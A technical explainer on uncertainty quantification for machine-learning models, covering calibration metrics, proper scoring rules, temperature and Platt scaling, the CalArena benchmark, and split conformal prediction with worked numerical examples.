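# Uncertainty methods classified by when and where they act: training, inference and post-hoc calibration

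## How uncertainty methods are judged and how they are classified

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A trained model, whether an image classifier or a large language model, returns an answer to almost any input, including inputs its training did not prepare it for. An uncertainty method attaches a number to the answer so that a person or another program can decide what to do with it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists close to a hundred such methods for language models alone. Some methods fit a single parameter to a trained model, while others train the whole model several times.

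The basic problem is that a classifier can be 95% confident in a class and wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that nobody may question such an answer, whereas a high reported uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in. Such errors are easy to find. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) shows two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

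A user wants a score that helps them decide whether to accept an answer, discard it, or pass it to a human expert. The confidence it expresses should match how often answers are correct, and wrong answers should receive higher uncertainty than right ones. A score can have either property without the other, and it can lose both when the inputs change.

### From logits to a stated probability

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

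p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, so the model's confidence, the probability of its top class, is roughly 95%. Logits of 105, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities because only the differences between logits matter. A language model repeats this conversion for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities.

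This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers given a probability of 95% are right 95 times in 100. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues, 2021) reports that deeper networks tend to put too much probability on their top class. Gillis and Trappenberg add that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that prompted much of this research, so miscalibration has to be measured for each model.

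### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the answers given 80%, about 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins. In the form that *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives:

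ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.085. On average, the stated confidence differs from accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, mostly because it is too high.

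A well-known flaw of ECE is that it can be zero even when the confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The model above is right 77 times in 100. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.77, all predictions would land in one bin and the ECE would be zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that, in general, predicting the dataset's overall accuracy drives ECE towards zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman raise the same objection using the example of a patient, who cares how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability.

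Wide bins can also hide calibration errors. If half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.7, but both halves are right 80% of the time, the errors cancel and the bin's gap is zero. Putting the two halves in separate bins would show a gap of 0.1 in each.

Discrimination is how well a score assigns higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. This is the share of all wrong-right pairs that the score puts in the correct order, with ties usually counting half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5. In the example, the 23 wrong and 77 right answers form 1,771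 pairs. If every prediction carries the mean confidence of its bin, the AUROC is 0.64. If every prediction carries a constant confidence of 0.77, it is 0.5.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* concludes that ranking is less useful than calibration in deployment, but that depends on the decision. A hospital with enough staff to re-read a fifth of its scans needs only a ranking to find the least certain fifth. If the hospital instead considers a missed error ten times as bad as a second reading, it should order the reading whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, which requires confidences that match the actual chance of error.

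Published results often cover only calibration or only ranking. In the table by Ou and colleagues, every Bayesian method has calibration among its evaluation goals, while most methods that compare several sampled answers have only ranking. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, complain that papers often report ranking results as calibration. They also note that researchers use different rules to judge whether free-text answers are correct, from exact wording to equivalent meaning, and then compare the results as if the rules were the same.

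ECE can also mislead when uncertainty scores are not probabilities. To compute it for such scores, *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* rescales each score u to a confidence of 1 − (u − u_min)/(u_max − u_min). This preserves the ranking, but the confidence values depend on the two most extreme scores in the test set, so a single outlier shifts all the others. The resulting ECE reflects the rescaling at least as much as the method.

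### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by stating the true probability. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If an answer is in truth right with frequency q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only p = q makes the first term vanish. The negative log-likelihood, which charges −log of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper. It is harsher on confident errors. Being 95% sure and wrong costs 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under the logarithmic one (in natural units), and the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%.

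Because these rules reward both calibration and informative predictions, they detect problems that ECE misses. Here are the scores for three versions of the same 100 predictions: the original confidences, the constant, and corrected confidences that replace each bin's confidence with that bin's accuracy.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.95, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.085 | 0.64 | 0.176 |
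| Constant 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.177 |
| Corrected (0.86, 0.70, 0.65) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.169 |

The constant ties for first place on ECE but comes narrowly last on the Brier score. The margin is small because the original's overconfidence nearly cancels the benefit of its ranking. The correction removes the miscalibration without changing the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. The 0.169 that remains after the best possible recalibration is the refinement error.

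### When the data change

All these measures describe a model on a particular set of test data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it meets in use. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of plants, which look very different after rain than after a drought, and a more extreme example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that is shown a picture of a bird. Softmax divides all the probability between cat and dog, so the network can still give a high probability to one of them.

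Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) observe in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that most uncertainty methods are calibrated only on the assumption that new data come from the same source as the old. Whether a score rises when the source shifts depends on the method. Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. Researchers therefore also test on corrupted data, such as the image collections CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply blur, noise and similar damage at increasing severity, and track how accuracy and calibration deteriorate. Another test mixes in inputs from a different dataset to check whether the uncertainty score separates them from familiar ones. This result is usually reported as an AUROC too, so an AUROC can measure how well a score detects wrong answers or how well it detects foreign inputs, and a method may do well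 at one and poorly at the other.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Two answers can be equally uncertain for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give fifty-fifty odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. Uncertainty due to noise or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned and could be reduced with more data.

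The difference matters in practice, for example when a team chooses which examples to label next. The team gains nothing from labeling examples that stay ambiguous no matter how much is known about them, but it will keep selecting them if its score combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on a single feature, so that some points look irreducibly ambiguous, but separate when a second feature is added. Haußmann and colleagues make the same point with a die, whose roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where on the standard theory no richer model would help. For nearly all machine-learning problems, though, "aleatoric" means "irreducible given this model and these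 inputs".

To put numbers on the split one needs several predictors, for example several trained networks or several plausible settings of one network's weights. The yardstick is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. If M predictors give the distributions p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + mutual information

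The total uncertainty of the averaged prediction is the sum of the members' mean entropy and the mutual information. The mean entropy counts as aleatoric because it measures the uncertainty within each member's own prediction. The mutual information counts as epistemic because it measures how much the prediction depends on which member is used. For numerical predictions, the total variance is likewise the sum of the average of the members' variances (aleatoric) and the variance of their means (epistemic).

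Two predictors and a yes-or-no question are enough to see the split at work.

| Probability of "yes" from each | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

When both predictors give 0.5, they agree that the two outcomes are equally likely. When one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, each is fairly confident but they disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the average alone does not distinguish them.

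The last row shows a weakness of mutual information. It falls almost to zero because each predictor has low confidence, even though the predictors still favour opposite answers. Gillis and Trappenberg report this criticism from Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who found that mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when the members' predictions are diffuse but distinct. A value of zero also does not prove that a model has no epistemic uncertainty, since predictors trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

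### Three stages and three places

Surveys have classified uncertainty methods by the source of the uncertainty, by the algorithm and by several other criteria. This report classifies them by when and where they act.

This report classifies uncertainty methods by whether they act during training, at inference or post-hoc. Training-time methods change the loss (the quantity that training minimises), the architecture or the number of networks trained. Fine-tuning counts as training. Inference-time methods do extra computation on every query without changing the stored weights. Post-hoc methods are fitted once to a finished model, usually on held-out data.

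Uncertainty methods differ in where they act, which can be the output, the weight space or the internal computation. Output methods work with probabilities or finished answers. Weight-space methods replace the model's single set of parameters with several sets or a distribution over them. The internal computation covers what happens between input and output: the hidden activations, the attention patterns a language model uses to combine information from different tokens, and the routing decisions that send tokens to different parts of some networks.

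| | Output | Weight space | Internal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Focal loss | Deep ensembles | Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) |
| **Inference** | Semantic entropy | Monte Carlo dropout | Uncertainty-weighted attention (UAT-LITE) |
| **Post-hoc** | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace approximation | Hidden-state probe |

In the training row, focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well, which lowers its confidence. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. SNGP constrains the network's layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in the network's internal representation, and uses a last layer whose uncertainty grows with that distance.

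At inference, semantic entropy draws several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off, which amounts to sampling different weights. *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses the variation between such passes to adjust the attention scores while the model is still processing the input.

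Among the post-hoc methods, temperature scaling divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. The last-layer Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights of the last layer; *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) reports that this takes a single pass over the training data. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a frozen model's activations whether the answer will be correct. GAPA, from *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), is also post-hoc. It compares new activations with stored ones from training and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

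The row shows when a method's distinctive work happens, but the method may also place demands on other stages. An ensemble of five networks belongs to training but also requires five passes on every query. Monte Carlo dropout acts at inference but requires a network with dropout layers. Some methods belong to two rows. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe, regularises the network's features during training and afterwards fits a density to them. Methods from different cells can also be combined. Hossain and colleagues, for example, apply temperature scaling to the output of their modified attention.

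### Two uses of "post-hoc"

The literature uses "post-hoc" in a narrow and a broad sense, and the same method can fall into opposite classes depending on which is used. The table uses the narrow sense. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of driver behaviour, also uses it, for methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust its scores with a held-out calibration set. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) likewise contrasts such methods with those that build calibration into training.

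Ou and colleagues use "post-hoc" in the broad sense, for any method that needs no parameter updates. Repeated sampling meets this definition, so their table lists semantic entropy as post-hoc, although all its computation is repeated for every query. The table lists semantic entropy probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a model's hidden states, under fine-tuning because the probes have to be trained. This report instead classifies semantic entropy as an inference-time method and the probes as post-hoc.

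Papers differ most on how to classify Monte Carlo dropout. Ou and colleagues place it under full training because the network must have been trained with dropout, while *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as "Bayesian Post-hoc Calibration". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "post-hoc" only for what happens after the model has generated its answer. A claim that post-hoc methods need little computation may therefore refer to fitting a single number or to generating ten extra answers per question.

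## Temperature scaling: correcting the output after training

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. A higher temperature spreads the probability over the classes and a lower one concentrates it. For logits of 4, 2 and 1:

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
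|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The classes keep their order in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which logits are larger. The predicted class and the accuracy therefore stay the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that the entropy of a prediction never falls as the temperature rises, and that no other linear correction of the logits keeps the predicted class for every input.

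Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer as dividing the logits by T. At T = 2 this means taking square roots, so 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 become roughly 0.92, 0.34 and 0.21. Dividing these by their total gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 again. A user can therefore correct a model that returns only probabilities, or the averaged probabilities of an ensemble.

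### Fitting one number

The temperature comes from a held-out set of labelled examples. The network's weights stay frozen, and an optimiser looks for the T that minimises the average log loss (the negative log-likelihood) on those n examples:

L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_T(y_i | x_i)

Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a logit 3 higher than the other on each of 100 held-out examples, and is right on 85 of them. Its confidence is 0.95 every time, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points. The log loss is lowest at T = 1.73, where the scaled confidence equals 0.85. This temperature reduces the loss from 0.50 to 0.42.

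Mattei and Loureiro show that, in general, the average log loss on the held-out labels at the best temperature equals the average entropy of the model's predicted probabilities, which is the loss one would expect if those probabilities were correct. In the example, the unscaled probabilities have an average entropy of 0.19, but the actual loss is 0.50. At T = 1.73, both are 0.42.

The loss is convex in 1/T, so any sensible one-dimensional search finds the minimum unless the model makes no mistakes on the held-out set. In that case, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. A perfect record on a few dozen examples is usually luck, so scaling then makes overconfidence worse. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this, but it also means that scaling can never correct an underconfident model.

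For numerical predictions, temperature scaling multiplies each predicted variance by T. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that read pulse signals from wearable sensors, gives the log loss for this case. Setting the derivative of that loss to zero yields a closed formula in which T is the average of the squared errors, each divided by its predicted variance. If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, T is 4.

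### The ranking of examples can change

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of classes within one prediction, but it can change how different examples rank by confidence, which is the ranking that AUROC measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the method as preserving the ranking of predictions, which is true only for the classes within each prediction.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
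|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The first example is less certain than the second at T = 1 but more certain at T = 4. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, which is only 0.1 in the first example. At high temperatures, it depends more on the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, which is large in the first example because of the −10. With two classes there is only one gap, so changing the temperature cannot change the order of examples by confidence.

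In language models, the temperature in practice acts on each token separately, so the guarantee that a higher temperature means higher entropy holds for each token but not for the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro give a counterexample with two binary tokens. The first token is nearly a coin flip. If it takes one value, the second token is also nearly a coin flip, and if it takes the other, the second token is almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.54 to 1.52 bits, because the first token now more often takes the value that makes the second almost certain. The effect is small and comes from a toy model, but it means that a temperature fitted on next-token prediction does not necessarily suit whole answers.

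### Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling has older and more flexible relatives. Platt scaling, from 1999, corrects a two-class model with two numbers instead of one. If z is the logit of the positive class and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the corrected probability is

σ(a·z + b)

Setting b to zero gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The offset b shifts all predictions towards one class, which helps if the model predicts that class too rarely, but it can change the predicted class.

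Histogram binning corrects probabilities without assuming that the error has a particular shape. It sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency of positive cases observed there. If 70% of the cases in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 were positive, every new prediction in that bin becomes 0.7, whether it was originally 0.81 or 0.89.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data by finding the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out outcomes. If four held-out examples have predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second and fourth are positive, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two are out of order, so the procedure averages them and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Isotonic regression can create ties between predictions but never reverses their order. The outer values of exactly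 0 and 1 are dangerous because a single later counterexample makes the log loss infinite.

With more than two classes, one can fit a separate two-class correction for each class against the rest, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Matrix scaling instead applies a full linear transformation, Wz + b, to the logits z. For K classes it has K(K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for 100 classes and about a million for 1,000. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, so each class has its own multiplier and offset.

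Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared these methods on 19 pairs of dataset and network and made temperature scaling popular. The mathematics was older: the statistician David Cox had used the same one-parameter correction in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated. Some of their results, as ECE in percent:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
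|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet images, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| Car photographs, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 10.50 |
| 20 News articles, averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 9.10 |
| Reuters articles, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image tests and in none of the four text tests, though it was rarely far behind. Their conclusion that it beat every other method on images slightly overstates these results. Fitting took a fraction of a second. Matrix scaling overfitted the held-out set on datasets with many classes, and on CIFAR-100 it left the network worse calibrated than before. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class,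 which suggests that a single multiplier could correct most of the miscalibration in these networks.

Their explanation for the overconfidence concerns the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the log loss further only by raising its confidence. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the log loss on the test data got worse. The network was learning to classify better while its probabilities deteriorated. (Changing the training loss is another remedy.)

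The study tested networks from 2017 and earlier and ranked the corrections by ECE, which can be zero even for a constant forecast. A fair comparison needs a score that also gets worse when a correction loses information about which predictions are more likely to be right.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Proper scoring rules provide such a score because any forecaster's loss splits into a part that recalibration can remove and a part it cannot.

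Group the inputs by the model's output, so that everything in a group received the same probabilities p. Let q be the frequencies with which the classes actually occur in that group. Write ℓ(p, q) for the average loss from stating p when the outcomes follow q. Adding and subtracting ℓ(q, q) gives

ℓ(p, q) = [ℓ(p, q) − ℓ(q, q)] + ℓ(q, q)

Averaged over all groups, the bracket is the calibration error and the last term is the refinement error. For a proper loss, the bracket is never negative and is zero when p = q, because predicting the true frequencies minimises the average loss. Under the Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome, the bracket is (p − q)² and the last term is q(1 − q), as derived in the previous section. Under the log loss, the last term is the entropy of q.

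Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the model's output can reach.

1. Let g be any function that takes the model's output and returns new probabilities. All inputs in a group had the same output p, so they all receive the same new forecast g(p).
2. The average loss in that group is now ℓ(g(p), q). Because the loss is proper, this is at least ℓ(q, q).
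3. Averaging over the groups, the loss after the correction is at least the refinement error of the original model. The function that replaces each p with its q reaches this bound exactly.
4. Now suppose that g had lowered the refinement error. By step 3, some second function h applied after g would bring the loss down to that lower value. But g followed by h is itself a function of the original output, and step 3 rules out a loss below the original refinement error.

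A function can raise the refinement error by merging groups that had different frequencies, because the output no longer distinguishes them. A one-to-one function doesn't merge groups, so it leaves the refinement error unchanged. Temperature scaling is one-to-one on the full set of probabilities, since anyone who knows T can undo it. It can still change the order of examples by confidence, as in the three-class example above, because confidence is only the top probability.

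The split also explains the constant forecast from the previous section, where a model made 100 predictions in three groups of different confidence and got 77 right.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.008 | 0.169 | 0.176 |
| Constant 0.77 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Each group's actual accuracy | 0 | 0.169 | 0.169 |

The constant merges all the groups, so the refinement error rises to 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177, the value for someone who knows the overall accuracy and nothing about the individual answers. A user with time to check 20 of the 100 answers would have to pick them at random. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, describe such a forecast as a way for a model to cheat. (They use "refinement" for the AUROC of right against wrong answers,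 which is a related quantity but a different one.)

### CalArena

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this reasoning. A correction's score is the amount by which it reduces the loss on test data. Since no correction can reduce the refinement error, any improvement must come from better calibration, and any information the correction destroys lowers its score. The main loss is the Brier score, because a single confident error can make the log loss infinite.

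The benchmark contains 1,791 experiments, each pairing a dataset with a trained model whose predictions are stored. Every method is fitted on the validation predictions and scored on the test predictions. Most experiments use tabular data. TabRepo supplies predictions from classical models such as random forests and boosted trees, and TabArena supplies them from newer deep and pretrained models. A smaller number of experiments use image classifiers, including eight models on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. This table gives the average reduction in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, so a negative number means that the correction made the score worse.

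| Benchmark | Experiments | Temperature | Platt (on logits) | Isotonic | Binning, equal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.44 |
| TabArena, two classes | 314 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 3.02 | 2.60 |
| TabRepo, several classes | 520 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −4.39 |
| TabArena, several classes | 84 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −1.81 |
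| Images, several classes | 20 | 4.09 | 4.52 | 4.16 | −5.10 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 0.32 | 0.11 | −1.46 | −65.06 |

The benefit depends more on the model than on which of the better corrections is used. Image classifiers gain a lot from nearly any smooth correction. On tabular data the average gains are small, and for two-class problems the confidence intervals include zero (0.24 ± 0.39 for temperature scaling on TabRepo). The newer tabular models needed almost no correction on problems with several classes.

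The results for binning show that ECE can be very misleading. On the two-class TabRepo problems, equal-count binning reduced ECE more than any of the other 19 entries but came last on the Brier score. On ImageNet, it improved ECE by 2.8 points but cut accuracy by 74 points. Ten equal-count bins are probably too coarse for a thousand classes. The top bin for "goldfish" holds a tenth of the held-out images, although only about one image in a thousand shows a goldfish. Even the clearest goldfish image therefore gets a "goldfish" score of about 1%, which ties with the scores for many other classes. These results are also a reason to reconsider binning's respectable results in 2017.

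To compare methods across experiments, Berta and colleagues use the win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats. With two classes, quadratic scaling (which adds a squared term to Platt scaling), Platt scaling on the logits, and the related beta calibration did best on average. With several classes, structured matrix scaling did best. It has the same K(K + 1) parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but penalises them in proportion to the number of classes and held-out examples. On the multiclass image problems, it reduced the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling, while ordinary matrix scaling raised it by 0.101. So matrix scaling performed poorly in 2017 more because it lacked suitable regularisation than because it had too many parameters.

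Structured matrix scaling also raised accuracy on those image problems by 0.8 points. This does not contradict the proof, because a correction can change the predicted class where the model's probabilities consistently favour the wrong one, even though it cannot add information. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class.

The four researchers who built the benchmark also developed two of the winners, quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling. They have published the predictions and the code, so others can check the ranking. The benchmark runs nearly all methods with fixed settings and includes no language models. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the matrix methods were too slow to run. The best result there came from a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution. Plain temperature scaling, which has a single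 parameter, was close behind.

### When to stop training

If a post-hoc fit can remove calibration error with little computation but cannot reduce refinement error, training should concentrate on refinement. Standard early stopping instead keeps the network from the epoch (a full pass through the training data) with the lowest validation loss, which is the sum of both errors. Berta and colleagues found that the two errors reach their minima at different times. In a typical image classifier, the network becomes overconfident and its calibration error grows while its refinement error is still falling, so the epoch with the lowest total loss minimizes neither error.

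One recommendation is to refine first and calibrate afterwards. After each epoch, the practitioner fits a temperature on the validation set and records the loss after scaling. They then keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest, even if the unscaled loss has already started to rise, and apply temperature scaling to it. This adds one quick fit per epoch.

The loss remaining after temperature scaling equals the refinement error only if the scaling removes all the miscalibration. This provably happens in a simple case, where a linear model separates two equally common classes whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an offset, as in Platt scaling. For real networks, the remaining loss only approximates the refinement error.

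The experiments support the advice, with limits. Two image networks, each trained ten times on each of three datasets, generally reached a lower test log loss under the new rule than with ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling. Stopping at the best validation accuracy gave less consistent results. On tabular data, the rule helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, partly because even a single parameter can overfit a small validation set. The theory for logistic regression predicts a 2% reduction in loss in one example and up to 25% under the most favourable conditions. Those percentages describe the mathematical model and are of little use for predicting the gain for a particular network.

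The theory also predicts which error reaches its minimum first. If most features are about equally informative, as seems to be the case for images, calibration error does, and ordinary early stopping ends training too soon. If a few informative features are mixed with many useless ones, as may happen in genomics, refinement error reaches its minimum first, and ordinary early stopping trains for too long.

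### Why a fitted temperature can fail under shift

Guo and colleagues state that all these corrections rely on the training, validation and test data coming from the same distribution. The fitted temperature reflects how overconfident the model was on the held-out examples, and it stays the same when the data change.

In the two-class model with a logit gap of 3 and an accuracy of 85%, the fit gave T = 1.73. If a dirty camera lens shrinks the gap to 2 and lowers accuracy to 60%, the scaled confidence drops from 0.85 to 0.76, leaving the model overconfident by 16 points. Matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of 4.9, and finding that value takes labelled examples from the dirty camera. If the data instead become easier than the held-out set, the old temperature can make the model underconfident.

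Collecting held-out data from several sources does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose half the examples come from a hospital where the model is right 95% of the time and half from one where it is right 75% of the time, with a logit gap of 3 at both. The pooled accuracy is 85%, so the fit again returns T = 1.73 and the pooled ECE is zero, but the confidence is ten points too low at the first hospital and ten points too high at the second. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes ordinary temperature scaling as a tool for calibration within a single domain. No other function of the output would do better, because the outputs at the two hospitals are identical. A temperature that varies with the input could do better if the hospital can be identified from the input.

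Inputs unlike anything in the training data are even harder to correct for. If the cat-and-dog network from the previous section is given a photograph of a bird and its logit for "cat" is 10 higher than its logit for "dog", a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence only from 99.995% to 99.3%. Temperature scaling uses only the logits, and these resemble the logits for a very clear photograph of a cat.

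## Conformal prediction: a coverage guarantee added after training

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one. The user chooses a probability, such as 90%, and the set contains the correct answer with at least that probability if new data resemble the held-out data used for calibration. Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities but gives no such guarantee. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, fits a single number to the held-out examples and leaves the model unchanged, so it is a post-hoc method that acts on the output.

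### From held-out scores to a set of labels

The user first picks an acceptable error rate α, for example 0.1 for 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when the model considers label y a poor fit for input x. A common choice for classifiers is 1 minus the softmax probability of y.
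2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n held-out examples, the calibration set.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. The set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30:

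| Softmax probabilities | Labels in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | first |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | first and second |
| 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | all three |

A classifier with more labels can also produce an empty set. If ten labels have a probability of 0.1 each, none reaches 0.30. An empty set indicates extreme uncertainty and always counts as an error.

With n = 8 calibration examples, k is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and returns every label. Using the largest of the eight scores would guarantee coverage of only 8/9, or about 89%. At least nine calibration examples are needed to guarantee 90% coverage without always returning every label.

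### Proof of the guarantee

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. For brevity, the proof also assumes that no two scores are equal and that k is at most n.

1. Add the score of the new example's correct label to the n calibration scores. By exchangeability, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
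2. The set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
3. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up from (n + 1)(1 − α).

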